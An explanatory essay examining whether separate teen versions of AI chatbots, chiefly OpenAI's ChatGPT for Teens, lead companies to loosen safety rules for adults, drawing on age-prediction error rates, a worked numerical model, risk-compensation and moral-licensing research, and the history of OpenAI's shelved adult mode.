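# Do protected versions of AI products lead companies to loosen safety rules for everyone else?

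## How one AI product comes to have several sets of safety rules

AI companies increasingly run one chatbot under several sets of safety rules. The most familiar division is by age. For example, the same app may allow a 40-year-old to have a flirtatious chat but refuse a 15-year-old. Some companies also have looser rules for businesses or for vetted specialists. A *protected tier* is a version with stricter rules for a defined group, and the *general product* is the version everyone else gets.

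A protected tier can affect people who never use it. When children and adults share one set of rules, a company has a reason to keep those rules strict for everyone. Once children have their own version, that reason weakens, and the company may relax the rules for everyone else. It may relax them more than is justified by moving children to a separate version, or cite the protected tier to defend a change it wanted anyway.

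The best documented example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a stricter version for users aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It moves people into this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

### The four layers of rules

A chatbot's safety rules come in several layers, the first of which is written policy. OpenAI has usage policies, which tell people what they may do with its products, and a long public document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest. They apply to every copy of the model, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can set and which it may vary by product or by characteristics of the user. OpenAI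 gives age as an example. Below these are instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users, then guidelines that give way to context. System rules allow one product to have several sets of safety rules, because OpenAI can apply a rule to teenagers but not to adults, and teenagers cannot turn it off.

Trained behaviour is the second layer. A written rule has no effect on a chatbot until the company trains the model to follow it, mostly in post-training, the stage after the model has learned from a large amount of general data. The model's behaviour can differ from the written rules. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the text, and no training process covers every situation that users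 bring.

The third layer consists of system-level safeguards around the model. These are filters and classifiers, programs that check a conversation for particular kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the ones used for the company's chatbot, Claude. The classifiers run during the conversation. If one detects what looks like an attempt to produce spam or malicious software, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether.

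The fourth layer is the account, where the company records whether it treats someone as an adult or a minor. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or receive alerts about certain dangers. A company can also warn the account holder or ban the account.

### One model with additions

The teen version of a chatbot is usually the same trained model with added rules, rather than a separate, simpler chatbot. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, contrast YouTube Kids, which YouTube split off as a separate app, with ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that switches on for users known or suspected to be teenagers. When OpenAI added its principles for under-18s to the Model Spec, it stated in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that the rest of the Spec still applied to both teenagers and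 adults. OpenAI's side-by-side comparison for parents, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, likewise describes the teen safeguards as applying "in addition to our standard protections".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives the technical account. OpenAI built the teen rules into Astra's post-training, so the same model applies tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and graphic violence whenever it receives a signal that a user is, or probably is, under 18. OpenAI supplements this training with filters, break reminders and tools for parents. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

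Because the version for teenagers is built on the general one, a company that weakens a shared rule or filter also weakens it for teenagers, unless one of the additions to their version provides the same protection.

The layers can also fail separately. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group at the American non-profit Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the teen launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that open talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no parental alerts across more than a dozen linked accounts.

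### Defaults and permissions

A product's *default* is what it does when the user has asked for nothing special. A *permission* is something it will do if an eligible user asks. Two people can disagree about whether a chatbot is strict because one is thinking of its defaults and the other of its permissions.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), described intended rules that give ChatGPT the same defaults for adults and teenagers but allow adults more on request. ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks and refuse a teenager who does. Altman's harder example concerns suicide. ChatGPT should not give instructions for it by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies that way. With a teenager, it should avoid the subject even in creative writing.

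OpenAI lets context override its weakest rules even without an explicit request, so asking for a realistic pirate counts as asking for swearing. Other defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction.

The difference between permissions and defaults matters to anyone trying to find out whether a product has become looser. A company can greatly widen its permissions without changing any default, and a tester who sends only ordinary messages would then see no change.

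### Sorting users by age

A permission reserved for adults works only as well as the company can tell who is an adult. Companies mainly do this through *age verification*, which requires proof of age such as an identity document, or *age prediction*, which estimates from account signals and behaviour whether someone is under 18. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists among its signals the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth the user entered. It can also change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move to the teen one.

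The technical standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1:2025, makes finer distinctions. According to the definitions reproduced by the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, *verification* starts from a confirmed date of birth, *estimation* uses a person's inherent features, most often the face, and *inference* draws conclusions from other facts. The Australian Government's trial of age-checking systems counted the way a person uses a service among those facts, so OpenAI's age prediction is inference. OpenAI's "verification" is sometimes only estimation, because an adult who wants to leave the teen version may, depending on the country, need to give only a live selfie to Persona, an outside company that carries out the check. The other option is a government identity document.

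Any such system can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had some 100 million under-18 users a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have been given the adult version. The 12 percent figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI may well have lowered it since.

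The system can also mistake an adult for a minor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, who had been put in the teen version and resented having to submit a selfie or an identity document to get out.

A company can treat fewer minors as adults by treating more adults as minors, but it cannot eliminate both errors. OpenAI chose to err towards strictness, committing in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) to apply the safer version whenever it was unsure. This choice disadvantages young adults. Biometric Update, a trade publication, concluded from the Australian trial that age estimation is least certain within two or three years of the age limit, and that a service wanting to be sure its users are at least 18 should probably set the bar at 21. Anyone aged 18 to 20 would then have to prove their age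 or accept the children's rules. That finding concerned estimation from physical features, and prediction from behaviour may be uncertain over a wider or narrower range of ages.

So the general product always serves some minors, including those the system has mistaken for adults and possibly those who use ChatGPT without logging in. Torney and Radesky say OpenAI had yet to show that it could detect teenagers who are logged out or who give a false age. When a company loosens its rules for adults, the looser rules also apply to these children.

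### What "loosening" can mean

Because the rules sit in several layers, a company can loosen them in several ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

The most visible kind of change is a change to the written rules. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which anyone can compare. But the public text may leave out details of internal policy, so a rule could change even if the text stays the same.

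A model's behaviour can also change while its written rules stay the same. Outsiders can detect this by sending the same prompts to successive models, but a drop in refusals does not always mean that safety has loosened. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests and also handled harmful ones more safely. Refusing fewer harmless requests means the model is applying the same rule more accurately. A drop in refusals would count as loosening only if the model had begun to help with requests it used to decline for good reason.

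A company can also weaken a filter, for example by setting a classifier to intervene only at a higher estimated probability of harm. Published safety scores may not reflect this change. OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without the system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, so a weaker filter would not affect those scores.

Finally, a company can enforce its rules less strictly. It keeps the same rules, model and filter, but sends fewer warnings or closes fewer accounts. Unless it publishes those numbers, outsiders have little evidence of the change besides complaints and leaks.

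A company might permit more in its written rules and strengthen its filters in the same month. Saying that a chatbot "got looser" therefore means little without specifying which layer changed, and whether the company changed the default behavior or what it permits.

### Three possible results of a protected tier

Suppose a company has a rule against flirtation for everyone because some of its users are 13. If it then builds a separate version for teenagers, does it keep the rule for adults?

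The company may decide to allow flirtation for adults who ask for it. If it would have written that rule from the start for a product with no children in it, the change is a *separation effect*, meaning loosening that happens only because the company no longer writes one rule for adults and minors together. The company's view of what is acceptable for adults has not changed. Many would call the new rule a correction, because adults are no longer held to a rule meant for children.

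Now suppose the same company also relaxes its checks for adults who describe suicidal thoughts, reasoning that vulnerable users have their own version. A product built only for adults would have kept those checks, because adults can be suicidal too. This is *compensating loosening*, in which the protected tier leads the company to loosen the general product more than the separation effect explains.

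The general product may also stay as it was, or become stricter. Work on the teen version might produce a better way to detect distress, which the company then uses for everyone. The two versions can also share some rules. OpenAI's rule that Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships applies to users of all ages, alongside the stricter rules for teenagers.

To tell the first two results apart, researchers would have to compare the actual adult rule with the hypothetical rule the company would have chosen for adults alone. They would first have to show that the protected tier had anything to do with the change. If a company launches a teen version one month and relaxes its adult rules the next, the timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the launch led to the change.

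OpenAI was widening what users could do well before it separated teenagers from adults. In February 2025, it revised its rules to favour "intellectual freedom", on the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model causes no significant harm (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Seven months later, Altman announced the plan to sort users by age. Later loosening could be a continuation of the earlier trend, and it might have happened without any teen version.

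Causation may also run the other way, with a company deciding to give adults more freedom and then building a protected tier for children so that it can. When OpenAI introduced age prediction, it wrote that the system "also enables us to treat adults like adults". This is better evidence of a link than a sequence of dates, because the company makes the connection itself. But the statement is equally consistent with a company that loosened its adult rules because it had separated out teens and one that wanted the adult freedoms first and used teen safety as a respectable way to present them.

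Both changes may instead have a common cause. Altman attributed users' growing freedom to models that had become "more steerable", meaning easier to direct. A model that reliably follows different instructions for different people makes both a strict teen version and a freer adult version practical. The two would then tend to arrive together even if neither had led to the other.

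## Why separating users might loosen the remaining rules, or tighten them

Whether a company has loosened its adult rules too far depends on the rules it would have chosen for adults alone, which outsiders never see. A worked example with invented numbers shows which factors determine those hypothetical rules and why people can disagree about them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sets its chatbot's strictness on a scale from 0, where it answers almost anything, to 1, where it refuses anything remotely risky. Teenagers are 10% of users, and the company thinks the right setting for them is 0.9. Adults are the other 90%, and their ideal setting is 0.5. The harm to each group grows with the square of the distance between the actual setting and the group's ideal. The company gives each teenager five times the weight of an adult because it considers mistakes with children more serious.

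With one rule for everyone, the company picks the strictness *s* that makes this sum as small as possible:

0.1 × 5 × (*s* − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 1 × (*s* − 0.5)²

The answer is an average of the two ideals, with each group counted by its size times its weight. That gives (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.643, a compromise that matches neither group's ideal. Altman described a real version of this problem when he wrote that some of OpenAI's principles, including teen safety and freedom, were in conflict.

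If the company can now separate the groups perfectly, teenagers get 0.9 and adults get 0.5. The fall from 0.643 to 0.5 for adults is the separation effect.

Sorting is never perfect, though. If the company mistakes a tenth of teenagers for adults, those teenagers are only 1% of all users, but each still has a weight of five, so the best adult setting is 0.521. Only loosening below that level is compensating loosening. If the company set the adult rule at 0.45, it would have loosened it by 0.193 in total, of which 0.122 is the separation effect and 0.071 is compensating loosening.

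The example treats all adults alike, which is its most serious omission. Suppose one in twenty adults is vulnerable, for instance because they are suicidal, and the company gives them the same ideal and weight as teenagers. The best adult setting rises to 0.597, so a company that chose 0.521 would loosen its rules too far.

The ideals are also open to dispute. An outsider can see roughly how strict the old shared rule was, but can't tell which ideals and weights produced it, because many combinations would have given the same rule. If the adult ideal were 0.4 and teenagers had a weight of 8.5, the shared rule would still have been 0.643. The best adult setting after separation would then be 0.443, so a company that chose 0.45 would not have loosened too far.

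| Assumptions | One shared rule | Best adult rule if a tenth of teenagers are misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ideal 0.5, teenagers' weight 5 | 0.643 | 0.521 |
| The same, but a twentieth of adults need as much protection as teenagers | 0.684 | 0.597 |
| Adult ideal 0.4, teenagers' weight 8.5 | 0.643 | 0.443 |

A real company also sets different rules separately, and can relax those on swearing while tightening those on self-harm. It has to consider revenue, competitors and lawsuits too. The numbers are useful only for showing what someone must establish to claim that a company compensated for protecting some users by loosening the rules for others.

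### How a protected tier could loosen the rules too far

Separating users might loosen the remaining rules by giving the company a public justification for changing them. In October 2025, Altman defended a plan to allow erotic content by linking it to the arrival of age checks. The company would allow more "as we roll out age-gating more fully", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. He cited the principle of treating adults like adults, which Quartz quotes him describing as "how we talk about this internally". The argument is reasonable for erotica, since a product with no child users might well have allowed it from the start. The risk is that a company uses the same argument to justify changes it does not fit, such as weaker checks on adults in distress.

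Whether the public would accept looser rules for adults may depend on how blatant the change is. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) tested when people excuse someone's bad behaviour because of earlier good deeds. Participants excused blatant wrongs only when the good deeds were in a different area of life. When both were in the same area, the combination seemed hypocritical. Protecting teenagers from a chatbot and exposing adults to harm from the same chatbot fall in nearly the same area, so a flagrant case would probably backfire on the company. But a gradual change to adult rules is much less blatant than the wrongs in that experiment, and people may not see it as wrong.

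A protected tier could also reduce outside pressure. Parents and regulators who worry about children push for stricter rules on the whole product, which also benefit vulnerable adults. Once children have their own version, that pressure may weaken. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) found something similar with environmental rules. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes run by companies, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra and colleagues argue that companies can deliberately use such programmes to prevent tougher laws.

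If AI works the same way, one company's teen version will do little to reduce pressure for regulation, but teen versions at all the large companies could reduce it a lot. Some of that pressure was only about children, and losing it is part of the separation effect. The loss leads to compensating loosening only where the pressure had kept in place protections that adults need for their own sake.

Staff at the company may come to feel that someone else is handling safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a version of this with two firms, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that then adapts it for a particular use. Each pays for the safety it adds, and they share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

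In a simple case of their model, again with invented numbers, each firm adds 0.5 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 1.0. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.8. The developer now adds nothing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.8 anyway. The developer loses a fifth of its revenue but saves the entire cost of its safety work, and with these numbers its profit rises. The specialist makes less money but still a profit, so it stays in the market. The rule has reduced safety from 1.0 to 0.8. Laufer and colleagues found that this happens in a wide range of conditions when the rule is weak and applies only to the specialist. Suitable standards for both firms avoid it.

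In an AI company, the team that builds the general model is like the developer, and the team that adds the teen rules is like the specialist. If the first team does less safety work because the second has a standard to meet, adults lose out, since no second team adds protections to their version. The comparison is imperfect because the developer cuts back when another firm will pay, whereas a single company pays for both teams. The same thing could happen within one company only if the teams had separate budgets or targets, or if staff mistakenly believed the problem was solved.

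Finally, a protected tier can hide errors in how the company sorts users. Once the product has a teen version, it is easy to talk as though all the teenagers are in it. In the worked example, a company that believed this would choose 0.5. With a tenth of teenagers misplaced, the right answer was 0.521, so the error would be small. With a third misplaced, the right answer would be 0.563. The company would then be three times as far off, and because harm grows with the square of the distance, its mistake would do about ten times as much damage. This kind of compensating loosening can happen without bad intentions, and better measurement would fix it.

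### How it could tighten them

Protections built for teenagers can spread to adults. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a feature called Trusted Contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an adult can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the feature extends to adults the self-harm alerts that previously covered only teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's account.

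This is a clear example of copying, and it shows that OpenAI does not regard self-harm as only a children's problem. The change is modest, because the product is different only for adults who turn the feature on and whose chosen contact accepts. Its effect also depends largely on whether the detection works, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of the teen alerts suggest it may not.

A company may extend protections to adults because much of the cost of a safety feature is in building it. Once the company has paid for a distress detector and trained people to review what it flags, covering adults too is comparatively cheap. The company may therefore offer adults a feature it would never have built for them alone.

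The remaining rules can also tighten when users who want looser behaviour move elsewhere. Suppose half the adults in the worked example want a strictness of 0.3 and the other half want 0.7. Their average is still 0.5, so the best single adult rule is still 0.521. Now the company offers a separate, looser mode, and all the adults who want 0.3 move to it. If the misplaced teenagers can't get in, the best rule for the users who remain rises to 0.72, which is stricter than the old rule for adults and teenagers together.

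For this to work, the company has to keep the looser behaviour inside the mode. If few people switch to it, the company may be tempted to loosen the default instead. The mode also needs a better age check than the rest of the product, since a teenager who got in would be using the product under its loosest rules.

### Do safety measures make people take more risks?

Economists and psychologists use the term *risk compensation* for the idea that protection in one place leads to more risk in another. The classic example is car safety. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety standards that the US government had introduced for cars in the late 1960s, which covered features such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars would drive faster or more aggressively, and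 he concluded from road-death statistics that this had cancelled out almost the entire gain. In his results, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

Later researchers mostly rejected the conclusion that the gain had vanished. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports an attempt to rebuild his regressions, which proved too unstable to use for prediction. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct benefit was much larger. *Give PrEP a chance*, which criticizes how HIV researchers have borrowed the idea, says Peltzman's results have since been proven wrong.

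Studies of other kinds of protection have also found small or inconsistent effects. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's benefit. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave participants an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, although the helmet offered no protection in that task. According to the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, one study of actual cyclists found that helmets made no difference to speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not.

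This research makes partial compensation plausible, which is enough to matter here. If a company made teenagers much safer and adults slightly less safe, total harm would fall, but adults would still have a reasonable complaint.

Otherwise the comparison with drivers is weak. A driver who speeds because he has a seat belt gives up some of his own safety, and he has a strong reason to stop before he gives up all of it. A company that loosens its adult rules mostly risks other people's safety, though it may face lawsuits and bad publicity. Adults using the general product are more like Peltzman's pedestrians, who got none of the protection and some of the extra danger, though his evidence for that pattern came from the same disputed analysis. Drivers also react individually and often without thinking, while companies discuss changes to product rules in meetings and leave a written record.

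### Do good deeds excuse bad ones?

Psychologists have a separate theory, *moral licensing*, that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In the study that started the field, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to show they were not prejudiced, for example by picking a Black applicant for a job. Those participants were then more likely to favour a white applicant for a different job. The theory predicts that chatbot company staff who have worked hard to protect teenagers will feel entitled to be more relaxed about protecting adults.

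*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small but noticeable. Two years later, a second review of 106 studies found almost the same effect. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages of published studies tend to be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* One method reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other reduced it to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

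Attempts to repeat the experiments have found smaller effects or no reliable effect. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) did not reproduce a finding that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. A much larger project, with 3,134 participants, did reproduce one of Monin and Miller's results, but the effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Xiao and colleagues later repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 people and found no reliable effect, according to Chambers's *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (2024).

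*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) was the broadest test. It repeated randomly chosen studies from the literature with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but appeared in 8% of the replications. In another 20% of the replications, people who had done something good then behaved better, the opposite of licensing. The rest showed no clear effect.

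The theory may still hold in a narrower form. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments and separated them by whether anyone was watching the participants. After correcting for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when someone was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. This difference would explain the poor results of Donnelly and colleagues, who ran all their replications online. It also suggests that licensing is mainly about reputation. People seem to use good deeds to excuse their behavior to others, rather than to themselves.

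An AI company acts in public, so this finding gives some support to the idea that it would use a teen version to justify loosening its other rules. It gives much less support to the idea that staff privately relax because they have done their good deed. The experiments also studied individuals, and the bad deed usually came soon after the good one. At a company, many people set the rules over months, and some of them have the job of objecting.

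Another large review, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), pooled 217 results from more than 31,000 participants. It found reliable licensing, of 0.25 standard deviations, when researchers measured whether people did something bad, but not when they measured whether people did less good. Removing a safeguard for adults could count as either, depending on whether decision-makers see it as causing harm or as giving up an optional extra.

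### Do responsible companies go on to behave worse?

Studies of whole companies are more relevant here, since companies make the decisions. Ormiston and Wong (2013) applied moral licensing to corporate conduct, predicting that companies with a record of responsible behaviour would later treat people worse, especially under chief executives who made a show of being moral. Nealon (2013), in *License to Ill*, a press release from Wong's university, reports that the data supported both predictions, with about one harmful action for every five good ones.

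Ormiston and Wong studied only 49 companies, chosen from the 2002 Fortune 500 because their chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. Journalists probably notice more of what such companies do, both good and bad, so the five-to-one ratio may not hold for companies in general. Nealon's main example is BP, whose chief executive praised its safety record two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. But BP's safety programme may simply have failed, which is different from BP taking more risks because it had one.

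*Understanding the dynamic relationships between CSR and CSIR* (Shao, Murrell and colleagues, 2021), a far larger study, found the opposite. Among 1,820 companies followed between 1991 and 2013, those that had behaved responsibly were less likely to behave irresponsibly later. On sample size alone, this result deserves more weight than Ormiston and Wong's, and it suggests that a company that takes care over teenagers is more likely to take care over adults too.

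Shao and colleagues also found that irresponsible companies tended to do more good afterwards. *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, based on nearly 3,000 companies over 15 years, reports the same pattern and treats it as causal, with companies doing good to make up for harm. The effect was stronger in industries where the public watches closely for harm, and AI is now one of those. A company might therefore build a teen version because it has been criticised, or because it expects criticism for what it will soon let adults do.

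Each set of results may be right for different companies. *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* combines company records with experiments on how managers think. It argues that managers relax when their company is doing better than its own target for social responsibility, and try harder when it is falling short. All these studies measure conduct broadly, covering matters as different as charity and pollution, and none examines the rules of a single product. But if the argument holds for chatbots, the company most likely to loosen its adult rules too far is one that already thinks it leads the industry on child safety. A company that has just been blamed for harm to a teenager would be more likely to tighten them.

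## OpenAI's plan for adult content and its separate rules for teenagers

OpenAI planned to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica well before it had separate rules for teenagers. It later said publicly that age checks would make this possible, and then built a version for teenagers. The adult version still had no launch date in September 2026. OpenAI and Altman gave reasons at most stages, so readers can see how closely they tied the two plans together and whether any rules became looser for adults.

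### From "grown-up mode" to ChatGPT for Teens

The plan dates back to shortly after OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. In a comment in a later version, OpenAI noted that many users and developers had responded to the first one by supporting a "grown-up mode". In December 2024, Altman publicly agreed with the idea, according to the news site TechYes.

In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its written rule on sexual content. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, reports that the company had previously prohibited all sexual content and now banned outright only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI said only that it was exploring ways to let ChatGPT write erotica in appropriate contexts, not that it would do so for anyone who asked.

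Six months later, in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had taken his own life in April, sued OpenAI over his death. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* describes the official pressure that followed. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry into the harm that AI companions might do to young people. A Senate committee scheduled a hearing on harm from chatbots for 16 September.

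In his post on teen safety and adult freedom, published on the day of the hearing, Altman wrote that OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If a teenager was thinking about suicide, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. Some adults might have to show ID, which he called a privacy compromise worth making. The lawsuit and the inquiries are enough to explain why OpenAI wanted stricter rules for teenagers then, whatever it intended for adults.

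In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said this was possible partly because age checks were being rolled out more widely. He also said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and that it could now relax the restrictions in most situations because it had better tools for handling such cases, a reason unrelated to children. When the announcement drew criticism, he compared the plan to R-rated films, which American cinemas do not let children see on their own.

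On 18 December, instead of launching the adult mode, OpenAI added its under-18 principles to the Model Spec and said that age prediction was in the early stages of its rollout. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the wider rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. OpenAI had meanwhile moved the adult mode to the first quarter of 2026. In March it delayed the launch again to work on higher priorities, and later that month it shelved the feature with no new date.

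OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, on both free and paid personal plans, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (2026). Nearly three weeks later, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the adult mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements about its models, lists no launch of an adult mode up to 24 November.

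### Why the adult mode stalled

The Financial Times gave the fullest account of the delay, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises. The problem was partly technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When engineers trained the models on material that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

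OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had a different objection, fearing that erotic conversations would lead users to form unhealthy emotional attachments to the chatbot. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The board of advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it would earn little relative to the risk to the company's reputation. By then, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

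The last problem was sorting users by age. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% in internal testing and takes this to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. The Decoder repeats a different measurement, that the system reportedly took 12% of minors for adults. Most of the errors in the 10% figure could be adults placed in the teen version, which would annoy them but would not show erotica to a child. The share of minors who pass as adults matters most for an adult mode, and 12% is high.

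How much that error would have mattered depends on how OpenAI meant to control access, and the two reports differ on this. The Next Web says the company was relying on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. The Decoder says ChatGPT's app code, where the feature is named "Citron Mode", showed planned age verification for users over 18. If every user of the mode had to prove their age, prediction errors would let in few children.

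Only the sorting problem depends on ChatGPT having teenage users. A chatbot with no users under 18 could still produce illegal scenarios, and its adult users could still become unhealthily attached to it. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Those questions concern adults, so OpenAI might not have allowed erotica from the start even if it had only ever served adults, and some of the planned loosening might have gone beyond the separation effect.

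### Was the teen version a condition for adult freedom?

Some of OpenAI's statements present freedom for adults as valuable in itself, whether or not teenagers use ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 Model Spec, it argued that people need a free exchange of information for progress and innovation, an argument that did not depend on separating users by age. In his September post, Altman lists freedom as the second principle, after privacy, and mentions the need to separate teenagers from adults only under the third, teen safety. He defended the erotica plan similarly in October, calling it "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" and saying that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

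Other statements make separating adults from minors a condition for loosening the rules for adults. The October announcement tied erotica to a fuller rollout of age checks, and the comparison with R-rated films works only if someone checks ages. OpenAI told Fortune that adults would be able to prove their age to "unlock adult capabilities". In January 2026, it announced that age prediction would enable it to treat adults like adults.

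Altman and OpenAI describe freedom in general as an aim of its own, but they make erotica depend on knowing who is an adult. The Model Spec's comment on "grown-up mode" also uses the phrase "age-appropriate contexts". A company would say roughly this if it wanted to relax a rule and the presence of minors was one of the things stopping it, which is the situation that produces a separation effect.

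OpenAI wanted to loosen its rules before it had a teen version, so the teen version cannot have given it the idea, but it may have made the idea practical. Between February and October 2025, OpenAI said only that it was exploring adult content. Altman set a date once he could cite both age checks and new mental-health tools, so the timing does not show which of the two led the company to go ahead.

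OpenAI does not appear to have used age checks merely as an excuse to allow erotica. It could have launched the feature once age prediction was running in January 2026, but it held back, reportedly in part because the predictions were inaccurate. It also announced no new freedom for adults in its two main posts about teenagers, the December 2025 post on the under-18 principles and the August 2026 post on ChatGPT for Teens.

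Altman's argument about mental health deserves more suspicion than his argument about age. The restrictions he proposed to relax existed to protect people in distress, many of them adults, so moving teenagers to another version doesn't justify removing those protections. Altman's reason was that OpenAI had better tools. If the tools work, vulnerable adults lose little. If they don't, adults are worse off because the company trusted its tools too much, not because it made a separate version for teenagers. But he announced both changes together, so someone who accepted that verified adults should be able to read erotica could easily conclude that age checks also justified relaxing the mental-health restrictions.

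### What the rules allow each group

The table compares the rules and plans OpenAI had announced for adults and teenagers by August 2026. The adult rule on erotica comes from the October 2025 Model Spec.

| Topic | Adults | Teenagers | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flirtation | Little by default, allowed on request | Refused even on request | Permission |
| Erotica | Refused unless the context makes it appropriate; steamy but non-graphic stories allowed | Extra restrictions on explicit and romantic content | Permission |
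| Fiction about suicide | Allowed on request | Refused | Permission |
| Signs of suicidal thinking | Support and crisis resources; alert to a trusted contact if the user has set one up | Support and crisis resources; alert to a parent with a linked account in some high-risk cases | Who receives an alert |
| Emotional reliance | The model should not encourage isolation or reliance on it | Also no romantic language, and no suggestion that the model has feelings or is conscious | Default |
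| Homework | Ordinary help | Reminders that steer students from shortcuts towards guided study | Default |

On sensitive subjects, the rules for adults and teenagers differ mostly in what they allow, and the restrictions on teenagers are harder to get around by reframing a request. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the ban on first-person romantic roleplay holds even when a teenager presents the request as fictional, historical or educational.

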